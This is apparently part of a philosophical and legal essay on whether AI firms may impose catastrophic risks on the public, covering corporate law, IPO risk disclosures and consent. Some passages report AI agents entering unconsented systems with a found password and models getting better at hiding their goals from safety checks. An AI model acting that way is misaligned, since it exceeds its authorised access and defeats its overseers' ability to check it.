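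He resembles the borrower in one of Owens's examples, who has knowingly borrowed more than he can repay and will wrong one of his creditors whichever he pays. The executive's creditors may have a just complaint against him if the company stops and defaults. But they lent for interest, which is partly payment for the risk of default, and bankruptcy law has a way to share out the loss, while the people endangered by a release have no such arrangement.

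## What company law demands of managers whose business endangers outsiders

American courts leave directors a great deal of freedom to be careful, though executives often say that the law itself, and not just a contract, forces them to put profit ahead of the public. If the law did force them, a director who released a dangerous product would have a respectable excuse, but she still wouldn't have permission from the people she endangered.

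### Why courts rarely punish caution

Suppose the board of a listed chemical company spends $40 million replacing worn valves that no regulation requires it to replace. Profits fall, and a shareholder sues the directors. A Delaware court would apply the *business judgment rule*, which presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. To defeat the presumption, the shareholder would have to show something like a director's secret stake in the firm that sold the valves. Otherwise the court would uphold the decision if it had any rational business purpose, even if the judge would not have spent the money.

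Judges show this restraint because they know less about valves than the board does, they see the decision only after it has turned out badly, and directors who had to pay for every mistake would avoid risks worth taking. Since 1986 Delaware has also let companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

*Pernicious Loyalty*, by the law professor Andrew Gold (2021), discusses a harder example taken from Einer Elhauge. A timber company could make large profits by clear-cutting its forest. This is legal, but most people think it irresponsible, and the managers incautiously admit that sparing the trees will never pay as well. Gold and Elhauge think the business judgment rule would probably protect the directors if they spared the trees. It would also protect them if they cut the trees down.

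The directors of an AI company who delayed a model's release for two months of testing would find their decision easier to defend, because they could argue that an accident would bring lawsuits, frighten customers and provoke regulation.

Delaware courts are stricter when directors are selling the company, and generally expect them to seek the best price for shareholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), applies a similar idea to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He says Musk's offer was so far above the company's value that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. This may overstate the law, since Time's directors lawfully turned down Paramount's generous offer in 1989. But if Gadinis is right, a conventional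 board might have to sell a dangerous technology to a reckless buyer. That is probably the closest Delaware law comes to the compulsion executives describe.

### The craigslist case

The best authority for the executives is *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and ran it largely as a community service. The auction company eBay bought 28.4 per cent of the shares in 2004 and later started a competing business. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a rights plan, or "poison pill", which in effect stopped eBay from selling its stake in one block. They said they wanted to prevent a future owner from running the site mainly to make money after they died.

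Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down. He admired the directors' wish to serve communities, but they had chosen to form a for-profit corporation and had accepted millions of dollars from eBay. He held that directors of such a company must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders, and added, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Boatright (2017), in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, reports that many commentators think the decision settled that a for-profit company may lawfully pursue only shareholder wealth.

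In eBay v. Newmark, Chancellor Chandler did not presume that Craigslist's directors had acted properly in adopting a poison pill, because directors can use such plans to keep themselves in power. He made them show that the plan was a reasonable response to a real threat, and he concluded that they had adopted it to punish eBay for competing. They had also made no serious attempt to prove that running the site as a community service was good for stockholders. Where the business judgment rule applies, he wrote, the court will not question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular company culture ultimately promote stockholder value.

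The remedy was also limited. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court cancelled the plan and a share issue but let the directors keep their staggered terms. The court did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements.

The case makes honesty risky for some boards. Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion, and releasing its new model early carries a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is $5 billion. If waiting would cost them $8 billion, they gain from early release, even though the public could lose far more than the company is worth. Directors who wait and openly admit that shareholders will lose money can no longer argue that safety is good for business in the long run. Elhauge's timber example suggests that a court would still not intervene, but a cautious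 lawyer would advise them to cite the company's reputation as a reason for waiting.

### What directors believe the law requires

Many directors seem to think the law gives them much less freedom than it does to protect outsiders at shareholders' expense. Jacob Rose's *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007) reports an experiment in which experienced directors had to choose between shareholder value and the interests of others. According to a widely quoted summary, 31 of the 34 directors would cut down a mature forest or release a dangerous but unregulated toxin to increase profits. Rose concluded that the directors saw the ethical problem but believed the law required them to choose the legal option that was best for shareholders. Because they put legal defensibility ahead of their own ethics, he doubted that more ethics training would change their decisions.

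The sample was small and the decisions were hypothetical. Some of the directors may also have used the law as an excuse, much as Armstrong's players used their roles. But if they were sincere, most of them misunderstood the law, because the business judgment rule would ordinarily have let them keep the toxin out of the river.

A director's mistaken belief that the law requires him to harm outsiders is a weak excuse. Directors of large companies have lawyers, and a director who is about to poison a river should ask them whether he has to. The mistake is a better excuse for a new director whose lawyers gave him bad advice, or who had read only the last line of Chandler's passage about "Inc.".

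### Breaking the law for profit

Courts do not give directors the same freedom to break the law. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Bouchard, in a later opinion in the case, *In re: Massey Energy Company*, described it as the worst American mining disaster in 40 years. Shareholders sued the directors over the company's record on mine safety. In a 2011 ruling on part of the dispute, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and explained that a director who knowingly causes a company to seek profit by violating the law is not being loyal to it.

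A director who knowingly has the company break the law is disloyal even if shareholders profit, as when a safety violation saves the company $2 million and results in a $100,000 fine.

Gold argues that directors can be disloyal even when they make shareholders richer, because loyalty can also mean "being true", which includes keeping one's commitments. A company's charter commits it to lawful business, and directors who break the law betray that commitment. He compares this with friendship, citing T. M. Scanlon's remark that there would be something unnerving about a "friend" who would steal a kidney for you. Gold admits that not everyone agrees about minor offences. Some scholars see nothing disloyal in a delivery company letting its vans park illegally.

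The American Law Institute's rules support the same conclusion. Section 8.09 of its third Restatement of agency obliges an agent to follow only lawful instructions, which is the limit that let the plant's manager refuse his order. Under the commentary, an agent also need not follow instructions that may expose him to criminal, civil or administrative penalties.

Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994) makes profit and shareholder gain the company's objective, but obliges the company to obey the law as a natural person must, even when this is unprofitable. It also allows, but does not require, the company to take account of ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business.

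For an AI company, whether an action is lawful could depend on the company's own safety framework. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer that does not follow the framework it has published. That is a small sum for such companies, but on Strine's reasoning a director who knowingly had the company ignore its framework could not defend herself by arguing that the profits outweighed the fine. She could, however, persuade the board to weaken the framework, publish the new version with reasons, and then lawfully do what the old one ruled out.

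### Failing to watch for danger

Directors can also be liable for not finding out what is happening in their company. The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid some $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them the information they need. A director may be liable for making no such effort, or for deliberately ignoring the system's warnings.

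Shareholders seldom win these cases, because showing that the system worked badly is not enough. According to the law firm Goodwin's memorandum *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), they must show that directors acted in bad faith, either by knowingly failing to do their jobs or by ignoring red flags. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a judge who called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law on which to win.

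The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless revived such a claim in 2019 against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries. Listeria in the company's ice cream had sickened many customers and killed three (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was essential to its survival. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court held that these allegations, if true, were enough to infer bad faith.

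Two years later the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it, and treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn acknowledged that the dead and their families were the primary victims, but wrote that corporate law recognises "another set of victims", meaning Boeing and its stockholders.

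Boeing's directors owed their duty to the company, so their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement to Boeing. The passengers' families had to make their own claims against the company.

Massey's shareholders did not get even that far. In November 2010, seven months after the explosion, a committee of Massey's board was still reporting that safety procedures across the company's mines were inadequate. Chief executive Don Blankenship left the next month with roughly $12 million in severance, and in January the board agreed to sell Massey to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. The Delaware Court of Chancery's 2011 opinion quotes Massey's statement to shareholders that any money from the suits would have gone to the company and reached them only indirectly. The right to sue passed to Alpha with the sale, and in 2017 the court dismissed the shareholders' claims because they had lost their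 Massey shares in the merger and could no longer sue. A criminal court convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he went to prison for a year.

The *Caremark* duty is also mainly about obeying the law and staying informed. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to extend it to Citigroup's directors after shareholders complained that the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The court said the business judgment rule leaves directors to judge how much business risk to take. An AI company's board would therefore probably meet its duty of oversight if it received detailed reports on a model's dangers, discussed them and then released the model lawfully. It might not if it never asked about the dangers. The duty still helps outsiders somewhat, because directors who have read the reports can act on them and cannot plead ignorance later.

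### Danger that no law forbids

Suppose no statute covers the chemical company's worn valves, and the directors, fully informed, vote to leave them in place. They have breached no duty to the company, because they have not knowingly broken the law or failed to watch for danger, and the business judgment rule protects them from shareholder suits. The neighbours may be able to sue in tort if a valve fails, but company law does not prevent the vote.

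The court's decision does not justify the directors' vote, because it settles only that the shareholders have no complaint. Similarly, a landlord who does not mind his tenant's all-night parties has not settled whether the people next door may complain about the noise. As far as their shareholders are concerned, company law leaves the directors free to replace the valves or not, but any justification for endangering the neighbours must come from elsewhere.

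Gold would call the directors' decision "pernicious loyalty" if they made it for the shareholders' sake. He means loyalty that is worth having in general but does harm in a particular case. He sees three ways to limit it: fiduciaries can police themselves, the law can forbid particular kinds of disloyal or harmful conduct, and courts can decline to punish fiduciaries who hold back.

The self-policing idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who repeats a joke that a good friend will help you move apartment but only a very good friend will help you move a body. A real friend helps without weighing the reasons each time, but a request to move a body should alarm him and make him reconsider. Gold doubts that courts could enforce this against most private fiduciaries, because people become alarmed at different points. Directors do not need a court to enforce it, because the business judgment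 rule already protects those who stop when a plan alarms them.

Gold shares Berle's worry about giving fiduciaries a general licence to put other people first, so he prefers narrow prohibitions, such as the one on lawbreaking, and accepts that some pernicious loyalty will remain. A ban on exposing people to serious risks without their agreement could be similarly narrow, but its drafters would have to say how much risk is too much, which would be difficult for new technologies.

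Miller's *The Morality of Fiduciary Law* (2021), in the same volume of the *William & Mary Law Review*, argues that third parties have a moral interest in having fiduciaries take notice of their rights. They also have reason to fear a fiduciary who overestimates what his duty requires, as Rose's directors apparently did. Miller thinks these interests support making fiduciaries liable for avoidable harms or giving them discretion to consider outsiders. He adds that company law can make things worse for victims by shielding the people who wronged them and putting the company's assets out of reach.

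Miller's proposal covers harms that fiduciary duties do not justify or excuse, which suggests that these duties might justify some harms. Gold takes the best legal example from John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky. A therapist's careless use of hypnosis leads a patient to believe, falsely, that her father abused her. This ruins the father's life, but courts have generally been reluctant to let him sue the therapist for carelessness. Goldberg and Zipursky defend the courts' reluctance on the ground that the therapist's loyalty to her patient leaves no room for a duty of care to the father. In this case, the therapist's duty to her patient does seem to remove a duty to someone else.

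An executive would need to show that his relationship with investors deserves the same protection. Patients must be able to speak freely to a therapist who is thinking only about them, and treatment would suffer if she had to consider how each session might affect the family. Investors do not confide in executives as patients do, and a company can replace its valves without damaging their trust. Even therapists lose their protection when lives are at stake. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California let a murdered woman's family sue because a therapist had reason to believe that his patient meant to kill her but did not warn them.

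### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both organized as public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to reduce the conflict between investors and the public. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company that also aims to produce a stated public benefit. Under section 365, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in its charter. Directors who give up profit for safety therefore do not have to pretend that safety will be profitable. Newmark and Buckmaster could have defended their free advertisements much more easily if craigslist had been a public benefit corporation.

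The balancing duty is easy to satisfy, however. Section 365 treats a director as having met her duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision was informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested, so a founder with billions of dollars at stake can still count as disinterested. Ortutay points out that a public benefit is harder to measure than a profit. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor she interviewed, expects the real test to come when the benefit becomes costly.

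Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Section 367 requires that they together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. A rich investor could sue on the public's behalf, but he might well prefer to sue the company for being too cautious.

The people the company affects cannot sue under these provisions. Under Section 365, the balancing requirement gives directors no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares company law in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India. It finds that directors there have ways to consider employees' interests, but that employees have exceptionally little ability to enforce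 them.

The chief executive of a public benefit corporation who cuts short a model's safety test cannot say that company law required it, because the statute requires his board to consider the people the model might hurt. The board has probably still satisfied the statute if it approved the release after an informed discussion. Anyone the model injures would have to sue in tort, as the neighbours of an ordinary chemical plant would.

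## What investors consent to, and what the public has not consented to

An executive may also say that his investors knew about the danger and accepted it. Frontier AI companies warn investors that the technology could do terrible harm, and they invest anyway. Adults may accept risks for themselves, so he can fairly ask what is wrong with running a risk that informed adults have agreed to.

### What consent does

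A person who consents waives only her own claims, which is why the plant's owner could not release her manager from his duty to the neighbours. Suppose she now offers each of the 500 neighbours $3,000 to put up with the worn valve for a year, and 499 of them sign. She would still save about $500,000 by not repairing it. But the last neighbour has refused, so his claim is undiminished, and because a failure would reach his house too, the owner still has to repair the valve.

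The 499 signatures may not show real consent either. If the owner mentioned only "some maintenance issues", the neighbours did not agree to a 1 in 100 chance of death. If she is the town's main employer and hinted that people who refused would lose their jobs, the neighbours did not agree freely. Their consent also covers only this valve for this year, and a mother who signed for herself did not sign for her children.

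### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is a good test of the executive's reply, because the company had given buyers an unusually blunt warning. In the registration statement it filed on 26 October, it said that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

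Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They fill 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and listed in June. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words and the one in Meta's filing to 15,600, according to a word count in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

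Some of the warnings are specific. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have bypassed them, and said that its most capable models could give real help to someone developing chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their goals, and that this may make it harder to measure how well they are aligned.

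Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that buyers had paid $83 a share for 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion. This exceeds the $81.3 billion first reported because the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the public offering for small investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

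These buyers gave about as good a consent as investors ever give. Nobody had to buy, and the warning was long, public and widely reported. They also accepted a structure that leaves them almost no say in how the company is run. The disclosure is open to criticism, however. The blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. In the sentence about catastrophe, the company discloses only that people inside and outside it have raised concerns, and it gives no odds. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Investors who knew that estimate were much better informed than those who knew only that some people were worried.

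Better information would not have widened the scope of investors' consent, however. "Investing in our Class A common stock involves a high degree of risk," Anthropic wrote, and the risk a buyer accepts is losing what she paid. A woman who bought ten shares for $830 agreed that she might lose that money. She did not agree that the company might kill her, and even if she had, she could not have agreed to it on her sister's behalf.

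Most people also bought no shares. Even if a different person had bought each of the 1.127 billion shares, about six in seven of the world's more than 8 billion people would have had none.

### How harm to other people appears in a prospectus

American securities law requires a company to disclose *material* risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold its shares. Harm to other people is material if it is likely to cost the company money, so companies describe it as a financial risk to themselves.

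Anthropic warned that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, and that this might lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage its business. It warned that an accident at another company could also hurt it by turning the public and regulators against the industry. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic listed bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances among the harms its AI agents might cause, in a discussion of who could sue. It also warned that people may come to regard its models as sentient, and that regulators might then restrict what it does with them.

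SpaceX gave investors a similar description of a harm that had already happened. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real women and sometimes of minors. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* reports that SpaceX told investors about allegations that people had used its products to make such images, and warned them of lawsuits and "loss of access to certain markets". MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning that Grok's "Spicy Mode" carries "heightened risks, including reputational harm". An investor could learn from this what the images might cost her, but the harm to the women doesn't affect the price of her shares unless somebody makes the company pay for it.

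These documents don't show that the people who wrote them care only about money. In the same filing, Anthropic's founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Both companies used the risk section for its narrow legal purpose. But an executive who says that investors accepted the risk is referring to a warning about the investors' own money.

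*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies often don't tell investors about the types of harm that AI causes. It sorts 9,001 incidents in which AI systems harmed someone, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in such incidents, into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, it compares what the company had disclosed beforehand with what it disclosed next. In half of these, the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either point.

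The companies disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for 2 per cent of incidents involving harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of harm but not the second. The researchers suggest that a harm tends to appear in filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. Victims of discrimination can sue or complain to a regulator, but few people can bring a claim over a weakened press.

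The study has some weaknesses. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did most of the classifying, although the main one agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The study covers only companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were still private. It also could not distinguish undisclosed harms that cost the company nothing from those whose cost the company did not report. Disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it fell only from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

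Allmendinger and colleagues favour making companies disclose serious harms to other people, even when those harms cost the company nothing. Disclosure would be useful, but it would inform the public without obtaining its consent. A neighbour who learns about the valve from a leaflet still has not agreed to the danger it poses to her.

A warning to investors can even count against the person who gives it. Suppose a landlord sells a half share in an old building and tells the buyer in writing that the balcony may fall into the street. If it falls, the buyer has no complaint about his losses, but a pedestrian it hits has a strong one, and the landlord's letter will be her best evidence that he knew of the danger. Likewise, Anthropic's executives could hardly claim after a catastrophe that nobody had foreseen one.

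### Why investors may accept a risk that outsiders would refuse

Under *limited liability*, shareholders normally cannot lose more than they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does. This rule lets thousands of strangers invest in a railway without risking their houses, and few people would want to abolish it. But because their own losses are capped, well-informed investors can have good reason to accept a gamble that is terrible once other people's losses are counted.

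Suppose a firm is worth 100. It can launch a product with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 50 and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out the firm and costs outsiders 1,000.

| | Chance | Shareholders | Outsiders | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| Disaster | 10% | −100 | −1,000 | −1,100 |
| Expected result | | +35 | −100 | −65 |

Shareholders who care only about their money will vote for the launch. They expect to gain 35 because their largest possible loss is the 100 they already have in the firm. If the disaster would cost outsiders a million instead of a thousand, the shareholders would still expect to gain 35.

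The same arithmetic applies to precautions. Suppose the firm could remove all danger by spending 20 on tests. It would then be certain to gain 50, or 30 after paying for the tests, which is 5 less than the shareholders expect from launching without them. The shareholders would pay at most 15 for the tests, but the tests would be worth up to 115 if outsiders' losses counted too.

The example leaves out shareholders' possible moral concerns, the risk to managers' reputations, and the benefits that success may bring to outsiders. A new drug, for instance, may save patients far more than they pay for it. If outsiders gained 100 from a successful launch, everyone together would expect to gain 25. The launch might then be worth the risk, but only because of what outsiders stood to gain. Outsiders would still expect to lose 10 in total, so they would have reason to ask the shareholders for some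 of the profit.

Compulsory insurance would do a lot to correct the problem. An insurer that knew the odds would charge about 100 to cover the outsiders' losses, and the shareholders would cancel the launch. But insurance cannot compensate people who die, and Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

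This has already happened to outsiders on a small scale. In 2026, while several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were testing how well their AI agents could hack, some of the agents entered the systems of organisations that had not consented. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed four such models to investors. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

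Companies often pay outsiders to try to break into their computers, under a signed agreement that lists which systems the testers may attack and when. A tester who goes beyond the agreement can face legal consequences. The organisations that the agents entered had no such agreement with the labs. The damage so far seems modest compared with the catastrophes described in the risk section, but the person whose information the model read had not accepted any risk. People who bought Anthropic's shares had accepted only what the intrusions might cost the company.

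### Savers and users

Millions of people own shares through their pensions, which makes them both investors and members of the public. An executive could therefore say that the contrast between investors who have consented and a public that has not is artificial.

Many members of the public are also investors, but a saver whose pension fund buys Anthropic shares has probably never seen the prospectus. Someone at the fund chose the shares, or the fund tracks a stock-market index that includes them. She entrusted the fund with her savings, so its managers may accept risks to that money, but she never gave them any say over her life.

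Most savers also own too little for the profits to make up for the danger. Suppose the disaster in the example would fall equally on 1,000 people, so that each has an expected loss of 0.1. A person who owns 1 per cent of the firm has an expected gain of 0.35 from his shares, which is more than his expected loss. A person who owns 0.01 per cent through her pension has an expected gain of 0.0035, and her expected loss is almost thirty times as large. People with no stake in the firm have the expected loss and no gain.

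The reply still has some merit. A fund that holds shares in every large company would lose money if one of them ruined the others, so the fund's managers have a financial reason to press for caution. If they pressed hard enough, the public would be safer, but it would not have consented.

A user who clicks "I agree" before using a chatbot may accept that it will sometimes give her wrong answers. But hardly anyone reads the terms, and a child who lies about his age to get past them has not given valid consent. Anthropic told investors that customers could bring legal claims even over agents they had set up and supervised themselves, so it evidently does not expect its terms to protect it from every claim. The terms also cover only the person who clicks, so a girl whose classmate uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of her has not agreed to them.

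### Cars, stoves and power plants

Everyone lives with danger from cars and power plants without having formally agreed to it. An executive might conclude that people consent to such risks, and likewise to AI, by carrying on with their lives.

Carrying on with ordinary life is weak evidence of consent. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone who opens a window to air a stuffy room, knowing that burglars exist. If a burglar climbs in, she thought, it would be absurd to say that he may stay. David Hume had made a similar point about government in 1748. He compared people who supposedly consent to their rulers by staying in the country to a man who had been carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who dislike AI could not escape its risks even by emigrating, since the catastrophes that the companies describe would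 reach every country.

The executive's better argument is that many risks do not need consent, a point Thomson discussed in *Imposing Risks* (1985). I may light my gas stove without asking the person in the next flat, although there is a tiny chance that it will explode and kill her. I may not play Russian roulette with her head, even if the gun doesn't fire. She has consented to neither, so consent cannot explain the difference. The odds and the reason for taking the risk seem to matter more. Imposing a 1 in 100 chance of death to save one person $2 million is much closer to playing Russian roulette than to lighting a stove.

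Requiring everyone's consent would also give everyone a veto. The plant's last neighbour could hold out for a million dollars, and among 8 billion people someone would object to any vaccine factory or airport. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this objection in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). He argued that informed consent suits medicine, where doctors can ask each patient about her own treatment, but not projects that affect large groups, where nobody can say exactly who is affected and it is unrealistic to let any one person stop the project.

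The executive is right about this, and critics who say only that the public never agreed to AI have not yet shown that he wrongs anyone. They need to explain which risks people may impose on others without asking.

Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a presumption that each of us has a right not to have others expose us to risk. That right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel, and someone who never drives still gets ambulances and fresh food. People who live near a power station face some danger, but they also get electricity, and other people face the risks of living near the chemical works and the airport.

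On this account, the plant's neighbours have a clear complaint, because the owner endangers them for a saving they do not share. Driving may be objectionable in some places for the same reason, since in many poor countries pedestrians bear much of the danger from vehicles they could never afford.

Hansson's account gives those pedestrians grounds to demand safer roads, which counts in its favour. A weakness is that someone has to decide what is fair and what benefits a person, and the people who impose a risk tend to judge both in their own interest.

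Societies have sometimes accepted the risk of a disaster that no company could pay for. American law, for example, caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. But Congress set that cap by a public vote, and operators must hold a licence, carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after a large accident. No comparable scheme yet covers frontier AI.

An executive could still argue that AI meets Hansson's test. Anthropic told investors that AI, if managed well, could bring "cures for major diseases within reach". If those cures reached a farmer in Malawi at a price he could afford, the exchange might well work to his advantage. But nothing yet guarantees him the cures, while shareholders have a legal right to share in the profits. The farmer also poses no comparable danger to the company's founders, whereas drivers endanger one another. Car makers added seat belts after people had died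 in crashes, and insurers paid many of the victims' families, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to improve the design or receive compensation.

The executive would therefore have to show what the farmer will get and who can stop the company if the danger grows. He might try to do this by arguing that the farmer would agree if asked, but the investors' signatures are no evidence of what the farmer would agree to.

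## Whether many small permissions add up to a permission for catastrophic risk

If people may impose some small risks on strangers without asking them, as drivers do, an executive can argue that each of his investors may impose a tiny risk on the public and that he has merely combined many of these risks. The nemo dat principle does not obviously block this defence, because he claims only permissions that his investors already have.

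Suppose the plant's owner sells it to a million shareholders with equal stakes. The manager still skips the repair, which saves each shareholder $2. Each neighbour faces a 1 in 100 chance of death, but if we divide that risk equally, each shareholder accounts for only 1 in 100 million. Across all 500 neighbours, that comes to five millionths of an expected death per shareholder. American roads see a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a 400-mile trip to visit a friend carries about the same number of expected deaths, counting the driver's own. Nobody thinks the driver needs the consent of everyone she passes. The manager argues that if a shareholder may impose that much risk to see a friend, she may impose it by owning a share, and so may the other 999,999 shareholders.

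The expected toll is still five deaths, and selling the plant has not made any neighbour safer. With 50 million shareholders, the manager could use the same argument to justify a valve with a 50% chance of failing. The argument must be flawed, but it is not obvious how.

### Nozick on the sum of members' rights

Robert Nozick seems to offer the manager some support. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that if people without a government joined private associations for protection, each association's legitimate powers would be merely the sum of the rights its members transferred to it. Essential Scholars (2022) summarises his view as a flat rule that a group may not do what its individual members may not do. Under that rule, the manager's argument would fail, since no shareholder may leave the valve as it is.

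But Nozick's own statement has an exception that lets a group do something no member may do alone, if the act consists entirely of parts that members have a right to do. For example, two farmers who may each fence their own land may together build a fence that neither had the right to build alone. The manager can say that leaving the valve is such an act, because it consists of a million impositions of a 1 in 100 million risk.

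Ordinary business seems to support his view. A delivery firm whose vans drive 200 million miles a year can expect two or three deaths on those trips. No single driver would cause nearly that many, yet most people accept that the firm is allowed to run its vans, apparently because each driver is allowed to make each trip.

Each of the firm's journeys, however, is a separate act that someone could perform without the others, imposing only that journey's risk. No shareholder can leave a millionth of a valve unrepaired. If she were in sole charge and left the valve unrepaired, she would expose every neighbour to the full 1 in 100 risk. Her 1 in 100 million comes from dividing that risk arithmetically, so she has no separate act to add to the sum.

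Nozick did not think that rights to impose small risks always add up to a right to impose the total risk, even when each right is real. He imagined many people who each punish wrongdoers by their own unreliable methods. The probabilities of harm would "add up to create a dangerous situation for all", he wrote, and others could then join together to prohibit the total. He also thought it would be too strict to ban all of these acts, since some could go ahead without ill effect. Suppose each of a million residents may rinse a teaspoon of solvent down the sink. A contractor who collects a teaspoon from each of them has 5,000 litres, and the fact that each teaspoon was permissible does not entitle him to pour it all into the river above the town.

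Permission to take each of many small risks does not imply permission to take them all. If I have promised to leave my sister one of the last two slices of cake, I may eat either slice but not both. Kirkpatrick (2017) makes this point in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replying to the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who argued that two common beliefs conflict. One is that we should not provide small benefits to many people instead of saving somebody's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death in order to give her a small benefit. If we do this for enough people, many get a small benefit and somebody almost certainly dies. Kirkpatrick objects that even if we may expose each person to the risk, it does not follow that we may expose them all.

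This reply cannot show that every large total is wrong. Lazar observes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that some small risks of serious harm will surely come true if we run them often enough, yet it still seems permissible to keep running them. If it were not, we would have to stop driving. So we need to know why some totals are acceptable and others are not.

The contractor's case also shows that pooling does not change what the person who pools has done. He has poisoned the river by a single act, even if every resident is innocent. The manager's single decision likewise exposes each neighbour to a 1 in 100 chance of death, however many people own the plant.

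### Parfit on contributions too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a case, retold in the New Statesman, in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. By the end of the day all the victims are in agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

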